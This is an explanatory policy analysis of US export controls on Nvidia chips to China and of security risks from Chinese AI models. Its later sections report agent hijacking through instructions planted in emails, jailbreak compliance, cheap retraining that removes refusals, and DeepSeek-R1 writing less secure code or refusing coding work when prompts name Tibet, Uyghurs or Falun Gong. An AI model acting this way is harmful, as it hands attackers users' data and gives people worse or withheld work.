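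The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November that Commerce had approved thousands of H200s for Chinese companies that the Pentagon alleges are backed by China's military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were among them, according to a Reuters report republished by ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). If the total were 10,000 chips, it would be 0.5% of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, but nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

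The Pentagon's view alone does not bar a company from buying chips, because BIS applies its own definition of a military end user. Alibaba has denied being a military company. By Moolenaar's account, nothing in 2024 marked DeepSeek as a military risk. In 2026, however, Commerce approved the buyers after another part of the US government had issued a warning about them. Commerce's licensing files should show whether it had good reasons to think the chips would stay in civilian use or gave the warning too little weight.

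Wyden and Neal made a more damaging claim in a November 12 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee. They said the approved buyers included companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses, which they called "cutout" companies, meaning ones that buy on behalf of someone else. The two Democrats relied on a *New York Times* investigation published five days earlier, so their letter does not independently confirm the investigation's findings.

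Small trading companies often register at an address they do not use, so an empty office does not prove that the real buyer is military. But the H200 rule requires a description of how the buyer will protect the chips. An official reading that description should have asked where the chips would be, and visiting an address is one of the easiest checks. If the *Times* is right, Wyden and Neal had good grounds to complain of "a profound lack of due diligence".

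They objected to which buyers Commerce had approved, but did not allege that any of those buyers had passed H200s to the PLA. The conditions on what buyers do with the chips are harder to judge, because few H200s appear to have been sold before Nvidia stopped shipping them to China in November.

### The buyers' edits and Nvidia's certificate

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees on December 2 that Commerce had shown the company its proposed conditions for the sales. According to the committee summary that Reuters cited, Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for feedback, and they sent back edits. Teter also joined a call with US agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position.

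Consulting the buyers was not improper in itself, because they know how their data centres work and a condition they cannot carry out would not protect anyone. But they also want the weakest terms they can get, and Nvidia wants the sale. Whether the consultation did any harm depends on which edits Commerce accepted.

The conditions rely heavily on what the exporter certifies, and a certificate is worth less if nobody at the company has to answer for it. After hearing from Huang and Teter, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. Huang had named Teter as the responsible person, but by Meeks's account Teter said it "really wasn't him".

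Nvidia replied by announcing measures to strengthen its safeguards. Huang told senators that the company had a team working to keep its technology from bad actors. He had told the House committees that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export-control laws.

Mast said Teter had "in many cases" given detailed accounts of Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government. If so, a seller can learn a good deal about its buyers, and Moolenaar's January claim that no one can tell commercial from military entities in China looks too strong, at least for large customers that Nvidia deals with regularly.

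### Megaspeed and the halted inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud company, has bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled some of them to China. Huang testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not.

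The dispute is partly about who owns Megaspeed. Since October 2023, US chip controls have also covered foreign companies with headquarters or a parent in China, so Megaspeed's ownership could determine whether it needed a licence. Senator Ruben Gallego put it to Jensen Huang that Megaspeed had been owned by a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang answered that he had never heard of the holding company and recalled a Singaporean business with a Singaporean owner, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

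The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, but Wyden and Neal write that it suspended the inquiry after Nvidia contacted officials. The lawmakers' letter on the Senate Banking Committee website gives a somewhat different account, relaying reports that the investigation was transferred to the Justice Department and later changed, after Nvidia's representatives had been in touch with Commerce officials. Both letters cite the same *New York Times* article, although Bloomberg also reported on the same day that Nvidia had intervened.

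Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, so transferring the case there does not necessarily mean that officials buried it. The reported sequence of events is more worrying. In August 2025 Teter corresponded with Kessler, whose bureau both licenses Nvidia's exports and investigates violations. Teter also reportedly called Kessler about Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive. A company may properly give investigators information about a customer, but Nvidia earned billions of dollars from Megaspeed, so officials had reason to be wary of its advice.

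The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in November 2026, about 15 months after that correspondence. The lawmakers wrote that officials at the White House, State Department and Commerce Department had reportedly known of concerns about Megaspeed without moving to block further sales. Huang told the House committees that Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company.

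American officials have also accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. The accusation is unproven. Beijing denies it, she faces no charges, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. Jensen Huang acknowledged on November 8 that he had an affair with her. He said under oath that he had not believed she was a spy, according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026).

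The affair matters for enforcement mainly because it might explain why Nvidia intervened. When asked whether Huang had wanted him to contact the government as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). This suspicion is not evidence of Huang's motive. Mast said Teter had not known about the relationship when he intervened. Nvidia also had an ordinary commercial reason to defend such a large customer.

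### The inquiries of November and December

On November 11, lawmakers asked the White House, Commerce and State to preserve records about exports of Nvidia's advanced chips, and to confirm by November 17 that they had ordered staff to do so. These included records of licensing decisions, enforcement actions and checks of Megaspeed's inventory in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. Those checks could be the best evidence of whether any chips are missing. Wyden and Neal made their own demand to preserve records on November 12.

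Huang resigned on November 12, but Nvidia reinstated him later that month. The House committees interviewed him behind closed doors for 12 hours on December 1, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). On December 3 he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia to preserve its records too. The Justice Department had meanwhile subpoenaed the company as a witness, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026).

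The House interview produced few firm answers. Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in a transcript of about 250 pages, and called this "willful blindness". PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reported the same figures. A chief executive might not know the details of individual sales, but if so, his assurance that Nvidia obeyed the law carries less weight.

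Lutnick is due to give a sworn interview to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. Scott had invited him to a public hearing on December 10, but Lutnick pulled out, then agreed to testify after Scott threatened to compel him, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. A Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air" about the department's work on chip diversion.

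House Democrats are also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick once ran and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chip exports. They have not shown any such influence. Democrats take control of the House in January, with Meeks in line to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee, so the inquiries will probably continue.

### The claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips

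Limits on the H200 matter less if Chinese developers can get stronger chips illegally. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had reportedly set up servers in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for inspectors to leave, then taken the servers apart and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia called such a scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no evidence of one but would pursue any tip.

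In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. If true, the claim points to a serious breach of the controls. But as with the State Department's statements about DeepSeek and the PLA, outsiders cannot test it.

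DeepSeek could have trained its next major model, V4, on chips it already had, so the model's size does not show which chips it used. The larger version uses 49 billion parameters for each token, about a third more than V3. Trained on the same amount of text as V3 and at the same speed, it would need roughly 3.5 million H800 GPU hours, or 72 days on V3's 2,048 chips. Twice as much text would take 144 days. Blackwells would have saved time and allowed more experiments. DeepSeek's published tests of V4's software show that the finished model runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but they do not show which chips trained it.

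DeepSeek could also have used Blackwells without smuggling them. Huang told the House committees that Chinese companies can use American cloud providers in South-East Asia that have these chips. Renting computing power this way is generally legal for civilian work. Evidence that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells would therefore not by itself prove smuggling, though renting would not fit the official's account of chips in Inner Mongolia.

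Huang once called reports of smuggling "fake news and Huawei propaganda", but later said of the same reports under oath, "I'm not denying it". His testimony weakens Nvidia's earlier dismissals in general, but it doesn't confirm what The Information wrote about DeepSeek.

House staff also asked Huang whether Nvidia supports Chinese AI laboratories that train models on Blackwell chips. He called the question hypothetical and said he had "no direct knowledge". His answer does not resolve what Nvidia did for DeepSeek, because Moolenaar's letter alleged help with H800s in 2024, and the question was about Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. Wyden and Neal's letter did not mention DeepSeek, but the records that lawmakers asked Commerce to keep should include any reply it drafted to Moolenaar.

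### Poor enforcement or unenforceable conditions

Most of the failures in the 2026 record have practical remedies that don't require predicting what the PLA will want in two years. Officials can visit a buyer's address before approving a licence, and can require a written explanation when Commerce approves a company that the Pentagon has flagged. Investigators can stay independent of a supplier while they examine one of its customers.

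Random inspections could also detect the smuggling of even a small share of a company's chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, Megaspeed's purchases would come to about 120,000 chips. A cluster the size of the one that trained V3 would be only 1.7% of that, small enough to go unnoticed in careless accounts. But if that many chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 200 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing.

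Inspections work only if the inspector can get in and the chips stay in place afterwards. A single visit would miss the scheme The Information described, in which smugglers waited for the inspection to end before moving the chips. Repeated checks or location tracking would make that harder. American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect anything inside China, where H200 buyers would keep their chips. BIS could refuse further licences to buyers that would not allow inspections, but it has no comparable way to recover chips it has already let them import.

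The government also has a financial incentive to license loosely, because it collects 25% of the value of each H200 sale through the tariff. Wyden and Neal asked whether political considerations had also influenced the approvals, noting that Huang and Nvidia had directed at least $26 million to Trump's priorities, such as the White House ballroom. They did not show that the money affected any licence. Still, a president who wants the sales can weaken enforcement without changing the rule, which is an argument for letting Congress review licences.

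Better enforcement would do very little about open-weight models, because a laboratory that passes every inspection can still publish a model that the PLA can download.

Megaspeed and the empty offices support Moolenaar's demand for strict enforcement better than DeepSeek does. If DeepSeek bought its H800s before the controls took effect and ran them in its own data centre, an inspector in 2024 would have found nothing wrong.

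## Whether Chinese models are a security risk to American users

Chinese models pose risks to American companies that use them as agents, which read outside material and act on it without supervision. In his letter, Moolenaar bases his request for a Commerce Department rule on Chinese models mainly on weaker evidence, a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups such as the Uyghurs. Few American developers would include such terms.

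### What OICTS can do

The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS), part of BIS, deals with foreign technology inside the United States rather than exports. Its power comes from Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued in May 2019 under an emergency-powers law. The order lets the Commerce Secretary ban or set conditions on a transaction if the technology comes from a company subject to a "foreign adversary" such as China and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Installing or using a product counts as a transaction, even without a sale.

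The office has used this power against a single company and a whole sector. In June 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating it, but did not penalise customers who kept using the software they already had. In January 2025 it issued a rule that bars carmakers from selling cars with certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with model year 2027. Carmakers must declare to Commerce that they comply.

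A similar rule for AI could bar banks or power companies from running listed models in sensitive systems, and require their software suppliers to declare which models they use. It could not remove copies people have already downloaded. The Commerce Department would also have to decide how much Chinese training makes a model Chinese, since DeepSeek built one of its smaller models on Meta's Llama.

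The car rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own products without sharing the changes. If Commerce copied that exemption, it would have to decide whether open weights qualify, since they are not readable source code. The emergency law protects the import of "informational materials". Courts cited that protection in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Opponents could argue that published weights are information too. Commerce could answer that companies use a model as a working product, like antivirus software.

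### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested the full R1 model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request.

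The basic version told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of customer, a political or geographical detail, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions did not change the coding task. The researchers sent every combination five times, collecting 30,250 responses from each model.

Another language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 responses as a check, and the automated judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random scoring errors would tend to make a difference between prompts harder to detect, and errors could create a false difference only if the political terms affected the judge's scores.

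With no additions to the prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes the effect as an increase of "up to 50%", which is a relative figure:

27.2% − 19% = 8.2 percentage points

8.2 ÷ 19 = 0.43, or 43%

A full 50% increase would have raised the rate to 28.5%. The Tibet prompt would produce about 82 more responses with vulnerable code per 1,000 than the basic prompt. The 50% figure does not mean that half of R1's code was insecure or that the rate rose by 50 percentage points.

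The size of the effect is uncertain. CrowdStrike ran each version of the prompt five times on each of 50 tasks, so the 27.2% rate represents 68 of 250 responses. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Among 120 altered prompts, one or two would probably show an increase this large by chance. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several terms, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and those subjects are unlikely to have stood out by chance alone.

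R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases R1 drafted a detailed plan, then declined to answer. CrowdStrike had added no outside filter, so the behaviour must come from the weights. Running R1 locally therefore does not remove its political training.

### What could have caused it

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine why R1 wrote insecure code, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained it to do so. It suggests that if DeepSeek trained R1 to comply with Chinese rules requiring AI services to follow "core socialist values", the model may have learned to associate certain groups with bad things, and then performed badly on unrelated work for those groups. Researchers call a wider effect of this kind emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's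 behaviour in areas the training never covered.

The flaws also look more like poor work than sabotage. In one example, R1 wrote passwords or other secrets directly into the program and produced invalid code. A competent reviewer would catch such mistakes, and any attacker could exploit them, so they would be a clumsy back door for Chinese intelligence.

Moolenaar acknowledges in the House Select Committee on China letter that CrowdStrike could not establish the cause. But he calls R1's code for the affected groups "substantially and consistently more vulnerable", while CrowdStrike cautions that it is less secure only on average. The rate with ordinary prompts matters more to his larger claim that free Chinese models could create a "systemic" risk across American industries. Lawfare reports that a Western open model in the same test produced vulnerable code 16% of the time, compared with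 19% for R1. A company that doesn't check the code would therefore face most of the same risk with either model.

### The government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a more general weakness two months before CrowdStrike published. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

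The most important result for businesses concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Hijacking doesn't require a political trigger, and a company that runs the model on its own servers is still exposed.

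NIST's summary does not give the rates behind the twelvefold figure. They could be 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company would treat those cases very differently. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. This matters more to a company whose chatbot serves the public than to one whose staff use the model to sort documents.

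Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department has an interest in promoting American models, so outside tests would be useful, but a slight bias could not explain differences this large.

CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models. It found DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with "mixed" results on safeguards and security. The 2025 figures for DeepSeek are therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

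### The case for using Chinese models

An American company can run a downloaded model without sending any data to China. The April 2025 committee report's warnings about data collection concerned DeepSeek's app and website, so they do not apply to a model on a company's own servers. A hijacked agent with internet access could still leak data to whoever hijacked it.

Open weights also let outsiders test a model, as CrowdStrike did, and retrain it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Inspection has limits, however, because nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its billions of parameters, and a developer can correct only the faults it thinks to look for. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that "auditing produces limited assurances",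 Semafor reported.

Chinese models appeal to American users mainly because of their price and quality. CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1 for similar performance, but by July 2026 American companies had stronger reasons to choose Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described the Chinese models as cheaper and more practical than the limited American alternatives. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, argued that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A ban would help those companies, but the security concerns could still be valid.

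Dependence on Chinese models is a separate risk. Fortune (2026) quoted Bresnick, the Georgetown researcher, as saying there was already talk of China denying foreigners its most advanced models. Beijing cannot disable weights that a company has downloaded, but the company could be left with an ageing model if China withheld newer ones.

### The House chairs' report on American companies

Moolenaar pursued the subject in a joint investigation with Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the April announcement, included the claim that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". The examples in the chairmen's November report are more modest, as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash,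 Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes them:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 customer-support interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
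- DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese model families to significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese model developer or had given one money. The Cursor case raises the most serious security question because customers use the tool to write their own software and did not know there was a risk to weigh.

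The report also says that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year from the leading site for open models. That is weak evidence of American use, since people all over the world download models from the site and automated systems may download the same one repeatedly.

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that AI models could be even harder to trace. DoorDash's answers suggest the models are much easier to replace than the equipment. The company said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately.

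*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", which is an inventory of the AI components in a product. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. With an inventory, Cursor's customers would have known what they were using. The restrictions on critical infrastructure would come closest to the sectoral rule Moolenaar requested in January, and would leave most private companies free to choose whether to use Chinese models.

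Such measures would not address the most alarming finding in the report, which cites an assessment that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyber exploits by itself. The model at first refused about 95% of harmful requests, but retraining it, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut that to between 3% and 6%. Criminals overseas can download the weights regardless of which models American companies are allowed to use. Better defences would help, and the report recommends them.

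### What Commerce has done

As of early December 2026, Commerce appears not to have proposed the rule Moolenaar wanted. Axios' unnamed sources said the department had circulated draft supply-chain rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, months before his letter, and that officials wary of regulation had blocked them. Commerce's main new rule of November 2026, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers remote access to American chips and does not restrict Americans' use of Chinese models.

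An interagency panel also approved adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Listing DeepSeek would restrict what Americans could send to the company, but would not itself stop them from downloading its models. Zhipu is already on the list, and its weights remain publicly available.

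The Department of Homeland Security issued the strongest federal restriction, an order dated July 24 and published on October 20 that told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies can request exceptions and that the order excludes national security systems. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it would not by itself stop an agency from buying a coding tool built on a model from Moonshot or Alibaba.
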